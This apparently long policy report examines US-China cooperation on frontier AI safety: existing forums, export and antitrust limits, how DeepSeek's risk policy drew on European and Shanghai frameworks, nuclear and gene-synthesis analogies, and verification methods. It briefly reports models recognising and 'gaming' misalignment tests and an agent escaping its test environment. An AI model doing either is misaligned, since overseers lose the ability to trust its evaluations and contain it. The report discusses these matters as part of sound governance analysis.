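### The bodies compared

| Body | Developers that take part | Sets rules | Shares incident reports | Reviews members | Punishes breaches |
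|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | American | Good practice only | Threats and vulnerabilities | On admission | No published penalty |
| AIIA | Chinese | Yes | No | Partly, through tests with unnamed results | No |
| CnAISDA | None among the founders | Proposes them | No | No | No |
| AI summits | Both | Yes, at Seoul | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | Some, including OpenAI and Anthropic | General promises | Promised | Outside tests "where appropriate" | No |
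| World AI Conference | Open to both | No | No | No | No |
| WAICO | None, only states | Not yet | No | No | No |
| IDAIS | None, only individual scientists | Proposes them | No | No | No |
| Track 1.5 dialogue | Business people from both countries | No | No | No | No |
| Government dialogue and channel | None | General principles on human control | Planned, between governments | No | No |

The claim that no shared forum exists is therefore essentially right. Developers from both countries have agreed to common rules only at Seoul, and no body that includes both can review or punish them. The American and Chinese bodies are not strong either, as the last column shows. Joining the Frontier Model Forum would give DeepSeek access to information, but it would not give the Forum the power to punish members, which it apparently lacks over Meta.

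### Export controls and antitrust law

Suppliers need a licence to provide American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the US government's Entity List. The Commerce Department added Zhipu (Z.ai) to the list in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March. Both would be natural partners on safety, since Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and the academy helped found CnAISDA.

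Listing does not forbid contact. An American developer can meet Zhipu's engineers, discuss published research with them and read Zhipu's system cards. The controls do not apply to public information, and since 2024 an exemption has let American companies share some less sensitive technology while writing technical standards. Sharing unpublished technical material is much more of a problem, because it may need a licence.

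Companies would often use a forum to share unpublished material. A developer that has just found a way around its model's safeguards can warn its peers privately, so that they can fix the same weakness before criminals learn of it. If one of those peers is a listed company, an American developer may have to choose between applying for a licence, saying nothing and publishing the details, and a cautious developer will probably say nothing.

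Even dealings with unlisted companies carry some risk, because the US government can extend export law at short notice. In 2026 it used that law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 over fears of jailbreaks, as the Asia Society recounts. A lawyer at an American developer would consider that precedent before approving a talk on jailbreaks in Beijing.

Chinese companies want the lists changed. Delisting was the request Graylin and colleagues heard most often in Shanghai, and Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. Those asking for delisting called it an easy way for Washington to show good faith. Critics reply that it would give a Chinese company real capability in exchange for goodwill. Graylin proposes a conditional trial with a few non-sensitive firms, which Washington could reverse. A narrower licence covering only safety information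 would fit the purpose better, because a company such as Zhipu can receive a safety warning without access to American chips.

Antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree on, whatever their nationality. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors jointly limiting output. A promise among AI developers to slow down can resemble such a limit. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

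The subscribers may well lose, because similar public statements do not prove an agreement. Still, the suit shows that companies can be sued over very little contact. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety, while Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

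A joint forum would also have to comply with Chinese law. China's Anti-Monopoly Law explicitly prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, although it allows exemptions for some agreements in the public interest. A pact to delay training would need official tolerance in both countries. Exchanging reports of past incidents is much safer under either country's law, provided the companies don't discuss prices, customers or release plans. But a company worried about losing a race most needs an agreement on the pace of development, which the law leaves less room for.

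### Whether to let Chinese developers in

The practical case for contact is that dangerous capabilities will reach China anyway. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, reasoned in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded around the May summit, that if Chinese developers were nine months behind, one of them would have a model like Anthropic's Mythos in nine months. About eight months after Mythos appeared, MiniMax restricted its M4 model because of its hacking abilities. The forecast has held up well, though it is unknown whether M4 is as capable as Mythos.

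Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Schneider's guests, argued that Americans should want Chinese tests to be better. American companies and hospitals would benefit if a Chinese developer caught a dangerous model before releasing its weights. Sheehan thought that Chinese developers' tests for frontier risks were far behind American ones, partly because companies busy complying with government rules did not add voluntary tests. He had low expectations of a grand bargain and preferred working-level talks that would share fairly general information about how to test models.

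McGuire argues on security grounds against relying on cooperation. In McGuire's account, the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with AI, and uses safety talks to obtain technology. It would not accept real limits while it thought it could catch up, and nobody could verify that it was keeping them. McGuire would allow a government dialogue confined to safety, but would combine it with much tighter export controls to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire expects that China would then negotiate because it feared American models. By the same reasoning, a company forum that included Alibaba or DeepSeek would give the Chinese government, which the United States accuses of tolerating theft, another way to obtain technology.

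Some of the evidence from Shanghai supports McGuire. Chinese developers generally told Graylin and colleagues that they saw safety as a matter of compliance. Several argued that the United States would supply more chips if it truly cared about safety, an argument that serves their companies' interests. But the distrust is mutual, and people who were willing to cooperate doubted that Washington would honour an agreement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. An invitation to join the Frontier Model Forum on its present terms might look like that to Chinese companies.

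McGuire's main evidence comes from diplomats in 2024, and engineers from two companies might behave differently and might also be harder to control. Sheehan concedes that learning how to test for a capability can help a developer build it, and experts on testing disagree about how serious this is. The danger depends on what is shared. A rival would learn very little about how to train a better agent from a report that an agent escaped its test environment through a badly configured account. A large set of realistic hacking tasks with automatic scoring could go almost directly into training. Details of a jailbreak fall in between, because they help a developer fix its model but also help attackers until the model is fixed.

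The proposals least demanding of either side are near the harmless end of this range. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, wants technical exchanges on evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents, and considers a sweeping framework unrealistic. At the Shanghai conference, speakers at a session on advanced AI proposed a common classification of incidents, a standard form for reporting them and agreed thresholds for urgency, with each country keeping its own laws. Companies could also share a list of named contacts and routinely send reports once the weakness had been fixed. Thorbecke also thinks companies and researchers could find ways to share information without a treaty.

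McGuire's objection about verification is much weaker against an exchange like this than against a limit on development. If OpenAI slows down because Alibaba promised to do the same, and Alibaba secretly does not, OpenAI falls behind. But if Alibaba shares three incident reports and hides a fourth, OpenAI still has three more than before. It would be worse off only if it assumed that no report meant no incident, or if it gave away more than it received. Companies can guard against the second problem by exchanging reports of similar detail and stopping when the other side stops.

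Security concerns are a strong argument against a joint forum that sets the pace of development or shares detailed tests, but a fairly weak argument against one that exchanges incident reports. A forum of the second kind would lack most of what made INPO effective, but it would at least give an engineer in San Francisco a contact in Hangzhou, if lawyers and officials in both countries allowed them to talk.

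## How safety practices spread without an agreement

Developers can learn from their rivals without meeting them because most safety frameworks, test software and research papers are public. An engineer in Hangzhou can copy a practice from San Francisco or London without anyone's permission. Political scientists call this diffusion. AI Frontiers credits the "organic diffusion of best practices through locally grown institutions" with making some countries' approaches to AI safety more alike, even though no global agreement exists.

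### Model documents

The most influential Chinese template is probably the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025. It is a guideline that any developer can adopt without signing it. It covers how to identify severe risks, set thresholds, test a model against them, reduce the risks and decide who is responsible. The thresholds include red lines for intolerable risks and lower yellow lines for early warning.

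The two organisations also tested 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign, for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between models, and AI research that escapes human control. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026.

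Much of the framework's structure came from abroad. Concordia AI acknowledges that it resembles safety frameworks elsewhere, and METR dates the first of those to September 2023, nearly two years before this one. The coloured lines can't be credited to China or the West alone. Chinese and Western scientists jointly proposed red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, proposed the coloured lines that July, together with a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve in proportion to capability.

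The framework, a research document, has since reached version 2.0. ChinaTechNews reports that the commercial developer DeepSeek refers to the framework's red-line categories in its release policy of December 2026, about 16 months after the framework was first published.

American organisations also write documents for others to copy. METR (2025) published a template safety framework, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, and put it in the public domain. A developer can fill in its own details and adopt it. METR also provides a Chinese translation, though there is no sign that a Chinese developer has used it.

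### Shared software and tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers. The same test can then run on another company's model with little extra work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that the Shanghai laboratory's work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in both the risks it studied and its methods.

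Shared software does not guarantee comparable results. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a 20 per cent success rate, while another that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report about 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Both could use Inspect correctly and still appear to disagree about how dangerous the model is.

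Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids this problem because one organisation tests models from both blocs. Concordia AI describes it as the first third-party platform of its kind in China. The platform uses benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis to measure the risks of misuse and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of the platform between the two reports, so some of the rise may reflect new tests, as with Artificial Analysis's index that autumn.

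A test can also spread from one developer to people who judge its competitors, and the competitors don't have to accept that developer's authority. Anthropic created a popular test of misalignment that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are threatened. Concordia AI used it in its assessment of DeepSeek. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, ran the test on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

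The test may be becoming less reliable. Neo Research found that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 per cent on this measure. The laboratory attributes the change to better general capabilities. The test's fame could weaken it further, because later models may train on articles that describe it. Testers could keep new scenarios secret, but they would then need to trust whoever they shared them with, and American evaluators have few Chinese counterparts they trust in this way.

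### Shared science

The International AI Safety Report gives the United States and China a common account of the evidence. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, China nominated a member of the expert panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were among the senior advisers. People from rival countries can work on the report more easily because it summarises research and does not recommend policies. A safety researcher at Alibaba who wants money for tests can cite it without appearing to take instructions from an American competitor.

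It is hard to say how often anyone does this. There is better evidence that taking part in international science changed the standing of AI safety in China. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that safety became a legitimate policy priority in China, though one ranked below economic growth, because prominent Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and supported a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

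Some of the same people also work for developers or advise them. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, both signed the call for verifiable red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. So did researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which released its framework the same week. StepFun has signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments, so a founder's support evidently does not ensure that a company will sign.

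### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also dates from July 2025, offers companies one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most advanced models on the European market. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who worked on the chapter called it a possible starting point for global standards. The chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy covers almost the same four risks.

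The list of signatories to the code that the European Commission published in August 2025 included no Chinese developers, and none appears to have signed since. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But the Act applies to providers on the European market whether or not they sign, so a Chinese developer with European customers has good reason to read the code. Signing also guarantees little, since Mistral, a signatory, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

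People now commonly use the code as a reference even when they compare companies outside Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code's requirements with the practices of eight developers. It names a framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In December 2025, METR added the code and a California safety law to its own comparison of frameworks.

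### How to recognise copying

Two developers may publish similar rules because one copied the other, because both noticed the same danger independently, or because each followed an order from its own government. Timing, wording and citations help to distinguish these explanations.

Timing is mostly useful for ruling out explanations. A document cannot be based on another that its writers could not yet have read. If a document appears soon after a domestic order on the same subject, the order is a plausible cause, but the writers may have copied the content from elsewhere.

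Similar wording is better evidence of copying when the danger itself does not explain the similarity. Almost any developer worried about severe harm would list cyberattacks, but two developers are much less likely to choose the same unusual name for a group of risks, or to define one of those risks with the same three verbs, unless they share a source.

Citing a document shows knowledge of it, but a missing citation proves little. Singer observed that ideas about governance last longer in China if officials can trace them to Chinese origins. A Chinese company therefore has a reason to cite a document from Shanghai even for an idea that came from Brussels.

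### Where DeepSeek's policy came from

The timing fits several explanations. DeepSeek published its policy 17 months after the European code and a week after Concordia AI's test results. Domestic pressure had also been growing. China issued its rules on ethics committees in April 2026, the internet regulator flagged loss of control and biological risks in September, and the draft export controls followed in October.

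However, DeepSeek was interested in these risks a year before the regulator's warnings. Chang and Hsiao relay a report that by September 2025 it had completed a frontier risk evaluation without publishing the results (*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). They add that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep such information confidential. If that is right, the 2026 warnings may have done less to shape the policy's content than to make it acceptable to discuss these risks in public.

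The wording of DeepSeek's policy suggests European influence. According to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the policy notes that people usually call the dangers it covers systemic risks or frontier risks, and then uses "systemic risks" for all of them. EU law uses the term the same way. The first version of the Shanghai framework used it for only one of four kinds of risk, alongside misuse, accidents and loss of control. The International AI Safety Report also uses it more narrowly, for effects on society as a whole such as lost jobs.

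The definitions match too. The European code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. 刘's summary of DeepSeek's policy has almost the same phrase in Chinese. It also lists the same sources of risk as the code: a model's capabilities, its propensities, the resources it can use and the setting where people deploy it.

DeepSeek does not seem to have simply translated the code, because its policy covers chemical and biological risks but not radiological and nuclear ones. The Shanghai framework and Concordia AI's test also leave those two out. Grouping deception, self-replication, collusion and uncontrolled AI research under loss of control would also turn the Shanghai list into DeepSeek's four categories. The categories alone therefore can't show whether DeepSeek started from the Shanghai framework or the code.

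DeepSeek's lightest tier also has a European parallel. The model framework in METR (2025) exempts a model from security requirements if it is weaker than an open-weight model already on the market. The European code has the same exemption, because a thief gains little by stealing weights when better ones are free. DeepSeek makes a similar comparison to decide whether to release the weights, which is a more consequential use of the idea.

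| Part of DeepSeek's policy | Most likely origin | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Systemic risks" as the general term | European code | Wording |
| Definition of loss of control | European code | Wording |
| Chemical and biological risks only | Shanghai framework or Concordia AI's test | Wording |
| Red-line categories | Shanghai framework 2.0 | Citation |
| Ethics committee | Chinese rules | Timing and wording |
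| Three tiers for each risk | Probably DeepSeek itself | No close foreign match |

The ethics committee is the clearest domestic contribution. Yicai Global describes it as newly established, and the April rules had just made such committees compulsory. Its seven-member minimum also matches China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science.

The European wording probably reached DeepSeek through Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework and called its own test of DeepSeek's model a "systemic risk assessment". In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. DeepSeek's lawyers could equally have read the code while preparing to comply with the AI Act, and the wording may have come by both routes. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have arrived at the European definitions independently.

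### Influence in the other direction

There is much less evidence that American developers have copied Chinese safety practices. The Americans published their frameworks first, and Chinese engineers are far more likely to read English than American engineers are to read Chinese.

Some Chinese proposals resemble later American ones. In July 2025 the World AI Conference issued an action plan that called for sharing threat information and for test platforms whose results countries would mutually recognise. Fourteen months later, Amodei proposed a global alert system at the United Nations, and Altman asked for shared incident reports. The timing allows for copying, but the wording is generic and aviation and cybersecurity have had similar arrangements for decades, so the two groups seem to have been responding to the same danger.

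DeepSeek's rules for open weights might be better suited to spread to American companies, because Meta, Nvidia and Amazon also release weights. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy has been described as China's first on frontier risks to deal specifically with open-weight distribution. But an American company had already used its central practice, testing a model without the server's guardrails. Before OpenAI released open weights in August 2025, it trained and tested versions of the model that were meant to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

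In the same exercise, OpenAI compared its model with existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones, to judge how much danger the release would add. Chinese developers thus influenced an American safety decision through models they had already released, without offering a safety rule to copy. Like DeepSeek's relative tiers, this kind of influence can lower standards.

Chinese practice could also reach American companies through Europe. If Concordia AI's experience affects what the European AI Office expects of outside evaluators, Google and OpenAI may eventually have to hire evaluators who meet those expectations. So far, the evidence shows only that Concordia AI had a place at a workshop, which doesn't establish that European rules have changed.

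### What copying leaves out

Companies can choose which parts of a practice to copy. The AIIA commitments have similar headings to the Seoul commitments but omit the most expensive part, the duty to stop. Lists of risks and free software spread easily because they cost a developer little, but a company under pressure from rivals will be tempted to leave out a promise to abandon a profitable model.

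Copying can still make a later agreement easier. If Google and DeepSeek both define loss of control as the European code does, they can compare incidents without first taking months to agree on definitions. They can also read each other's test results more critically if their engineers know the same software.

Adopting similar safety rules does not give Google or DeepSeek standing to object when the other breaks one. Suppose DeepSeek released the weights of a model in its highest tier without finding the safety margin that its policy requires. Google could complain publicly, but DeepSeek could reply that it never promised Google anything. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote the framework that sets the red lines, but citing it does not make DeepSeek answerable to them. The European Commission could act if the release broke the AI Act, but not merely because DeepSeek had ignored its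 own policy.

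## What other industries show about checking promises between rival countries

Nuclear operators and companies that make DNA to order both regulate themselves across political divides. The nuclear arrangement dates from the Cold War and brings foreign reviewers into power plants. The DNA arrangement is looser, but its members compete for the same customers, as AI developers do.

### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

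INPO, the American operators' institute, has an international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which was founded before the Berlin Wall fell. Nearly all of the world's 150 nuclear operating organisations, from 31 countries, met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign its charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

The explosion at Chernobyl three years earlier had given both sides a reason to attend. According to a Soviet account in the IAEA Bulletin (1990), neither Soviet experts nor the public had taken the American accident at Three Mile Island very seriously, but Chernobyl turned Soviet opinion sharply against nuclear power. According to WANO, operators realised after Chernobyl that an accident at one plant affected every other. Lord Marshall, who chaired Britain's main electricity generator, told the founders it was sad that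 they had needed accidents to persuade them.

Chernobyl is good evidence that the consequences of an accident can cross a political divide, but they may not. Three Mile Island led American operators to found INPO within the year but changed little in the Soviet Union. AI could follow the same pattern. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed Amodei but did not persuade Beijing to support a slowdown, and Chinese developers might react more strongly to an accident of their own.

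WANO has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London. Each centre answers to its own regional board, which probably made it easier for Soviet operators to join. The association began with visits, and within two years staff from every Soviet nuclear plant had visited plants in the West and Western staff had visited every Soviet plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. An international team carried out the first peer review in 1992, at Paks in Hungary, and it took until the end of 2009 for every commercial plant in the world to host one.

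Alexey Kovynev, a former operator at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, described the procedure in Nuclear Engineering International after taking part in a review. About six months before a review, the plant sends the reviewers its procedures, performance data and analyses of past events. The team has a leader and up to 25 experienced people from member organisations, including foreigners. They spend at least ten long working days at the plant watching crews, interviewing staff and comparing what they find with a written description of good performance. They then present the main weaknesses to the operator's chief executive. A smaller team usually returns two years later to see what has changed.

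Only the operator and WANO's regional centres receive the review report. Kovynev argues that workers would tell reviewers less if their answers became public. But WANO shares lessons from accidents with all members. Six days after the Fukushima accident in 2011, it sent out a special report, and within two months every other nuclear plant in the world had replied in detail.

WANO's penalties are weaker than its inspections. If an operator ignores a review, WANO sends more visitors and special reports, and eventually confronts the company's board. INPO also rates each American plant on a four-level scale, and the rating affects the plant's insurance premiums. The World Nuclear Association says INPO's sanctions are tighter because it works within one national legal and regulatory system. WANO's members approved sanctions for non-compliance only after Fukushima, when they also extended the reviews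 to some aspects of plant design.

Governments mostly stayed out of the association. The British government sent nobody to the launch, though a minister told Parliament that the association was welcome, according to Hansard (1989). The Soviet state owned its plants, however, so their operators could not have joined without its consent.

The association has also survived a war between members' countries. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, WANO's board moved Ukraine's nuclear operator from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The operator stayed in WANO, which still lists Moscow among its centres. An association of AI developers with offices in San Francisco and Shanghai might survive a diplomatic crisis by letting members switch offices.

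### Companies that make DNA to order

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. A customer could ask for part of a dangerous virus, so in 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen orders in the same way. They had about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, according to *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, from ATUM (formerly DNA2.0), one of the founders.

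Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have to screen both the sequence and the customer. If an order matches a gene from a dangerous organism, the company needs to know who wants it and why before deciding whether to fill it. The consortium's updated protocol (2018) also covers data handling, and it keeps members in line with guidance from the US health department and other standards.

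At least one member is clearly Chinese. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2017) announced that BGI Bio-Solutions, the gene-synthesis company of the Chinese genomics group BGI, had joined. GenScript, one of the five founders, is harder to classify because it began in New Jersey in 2002 but is listed in Hong Kong. BioSpace reports that a US House committee has asked the FBI for a briefing on GenScript's links to China. Helping to found a safety body with American competitors evidently did not protect the company from suspicion in Washington.

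The consortium has published much more about what members must do than about who checks that they do it. With the authorities' permission, an outsider could test a member company by ordering a disguised fragment of a dangerous sequence and seeing whether the company fills the order. The test is crude, but it requires no access to the company's laboratory or customer records.

Non-members are a larger problem. Suppose nine of ten suppliers screen their orders and a determined buyer tries them in random order. The buyer will need five or six attempts on average to reach the one that doesn't screen, even if its market share is tiny. Similarly, someone Anthropic's models refuse to help can turn to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards.

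The American government tried to close the gap through buyers. Its screening framework, which followed a 2023 executive order on AI, was meant to require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that attest to screening, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. This gives foreign suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but private buyers can still use suppliers that don't.

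Chinese scientists have also recommended gene synthesis screening, even though they trace the safety practice to the United States. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, argue that China needs new tools to supplement its four-category list of dangerous organisms, because synthesis can produce genes that fit none of the categories.

### How much competition weakens the comparison

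| Condition | Nuclear operators | Gene-synthesis companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hazard | Yes, and Chernobyl proved it | Yes, without a comparable disaster | Yes, without a comparable disaster |
| Direct competition | Little | Strong | Strong |
| Government consent | Yes | Yes, with official guidance | For talks between governments, but not yet for a company forum |
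| Inspection by peers | Yes, on site | None announced | None across the divide |
| Common rules | Yes | Yes | Only the Seoul commitments |

Frontier AI has the shared hazard but few of the other conditions. Analysts disagree about how useful such comparisons are. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) credits industry bodies with a key role in making nuclear power and aviation safer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports that critics often reject nuclear-inspired proposals because the two fields differ so much, but that the analogy can still inform policy.

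Gene-synthesis companies compete and still have common rules, so competition alone does not rule them out. The cost of the rule matters more. Nearly all DNA orders are harmless, so a company that refuses the dangerous ones loses very little revenue. In the earlier game, cutting the one-off gain from breaking the rule from 4 to 0.2 lowers the minimum discount factor needed to keep the rule from 0.5 to about 0.05, so even a very impatient firm would keep it.

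AI developers could adopt some rules of this kind without serious harm to their business, such as refusing to help with biological weapons or checking who gets access to a model's hacking abilities. Delaying a flagship model would hurt them much more, and neither older industry asks its members for anything similar. WANO, for example, does not ask its members to generate less electricity so that operators abroad can catch up on safety.

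Competition also makes inspection harder. A nuclear operator loses little if a foreign engineer learns how its control room handles a shift change, but an Alibaba engineer who spent ten days inside OpenAI could learn a lot about training better models. The problem exists between American companies too. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Those models were already on sale, so the tests would have revealed far less than a visit.

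The comparison with other industries therefore works fairly well for sharing incident reports and screening dangerous users, but it is weak for peer review inside laboratories and weaker still for limits on development.

### What an outsider can check today

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists and contains thresholds | Whether staff follow it |
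| Publish a system card | Whether it came out by launch, and some of its results | Unfavourable tests that the developer left out |
| Make an open-weight model safe | How the model behaves in any test the outsider can afford | How the developer trained it |
| Protect a model behind an API | Whether known attacks get through | Whether some customers get a version with fewer safeguards |
| Delay training | Almost nothing | Whether training has begun |
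| Limit the use of unreleased models | Almost nothing | Which models staff run, and for what |

Chinese developers can read American companies' frameworks and system cards but have little access to those companies' best models. American developers have had less documentation on Chinese models but, until recently, could test more of the models themselves.

The promises that would matter most in a race are the hardest to check. Alibaba cannot confirm that Anthropic is keeping to its training delay or its 14-day wait, and Anthropic cannot confirm that MiniMax gives M4's full capabilities only to approved institutions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight.

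### Turning a promise into a claim that others can check

On 24 November 2026, twelve American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws lessons from past cooperation and examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that identifying workable ones will take more research, testing and contact with authorities and companies.

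Arms control supplies the best-known precedents between rival powers. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks, as War on the Rocks recounts. Countries could similarly reach an AI agreement that covers published documents but leaves out internal training.

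A narrow measurement can replace a broad inspection. To check compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used a device that told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because no instrument can show that a model will do no harm.

That objection applies to claims about safety but much less to claims about computing. "Our next model is safe" is too vague to check, but records could confirm or refute the claim that "no training run at this site has used more than 10²⁷ operations." *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works with limits on computing power for this reason. A developer could respect such a limit and still build something dangerous, and the paper acknowledges that these limits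 are a stand-in for rules about safety itself.

### What each approach could confirm and expose

Oversight relies on people, such as auditors, inspectors, legally protected whistleblowers and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed. They could confirm that a company ran its safety tests before a launch and that managers did not overrule the results. They would also see plans, research and customer information, so this approach exposes the most to a rival.

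However, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing beside a computer can tell almost nothing about what it is calculating without special tools. A team like WANO's could watch a reactor crew respond to an alarm, but it could walk through a data centre without knowing whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers.

Cryptographic proofs can confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it. Lawfare describes how this could work between the United States and China. The two sides would agree on a program, such as a safety test. The developer would run it on its private model and send back the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data. The other side would learn the result but not the model's weights. Dong's article from Tsinghua University, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, supports the same idea and adds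 tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

Developers could use a simple version without waiting for a treaty. DeepSeek, for example, could keep its record of a model's safety margin private and publish only the record's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the record. The code would not reveal the record's contents. In a later dispute, DeepSeek could show the record to an auditor, who would recompute the code and confirm that the company had not changed the margin since publishing it. This would not show that the margin was sensible.

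Infrastructure-based checks cover chips, data centres and power supplies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. The check gives only a rough location and does not show what the chip is doing.

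Inspectors could confirm more with records of chip use. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity. The site would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁷ operations. If the developer hid a tenth of the chips and used only those, it would need nearly eight years. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips and still have time to catch a very large training run, but not one a hundred times smaller, which the hidden chips could finish in about a month. A rival could also learn from the records how much computing power a company has, which is commercially and perhaps militarily useful.

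The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concludes that countries could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. They could verify some with existing hardware, while others would need heavy investment in new equipment.

### The objections about secrecy and cheating

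Companies and governments may refuse any check that could leak weights, training methods or military work, so proposals usually keep the checks very narrow. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, proposes that the parties define a small set of claims to check and withhold everything else, including weights, training data and customer data. Some recent Nvidia chips can already hide computation from the machine's operator, but only for less sensitive work and on a limited scale.

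This reply is mathematically sound, but both governments would still have to trust the hardware. An American chip would be certifying facts to both of them, and Chinese buyers already fear tampering. Officials in Washington would be just as suspicious of a certificate from a Huawei chip. The two sides would probably have to design or inspect the equipment together, which is why Shih and colleagues discuss research that both can trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification well suited to joint work, despite the risk that cooperation on safety can also advance a rival's capabilities.

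The harder objection is that a country could cheat by training models in an undeclared data centre, which no record from the declared ones would reveal. Researchers could also find methods that need much less computing power, so that a limit on training no longer limits capability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing work on verification may even help evaders.

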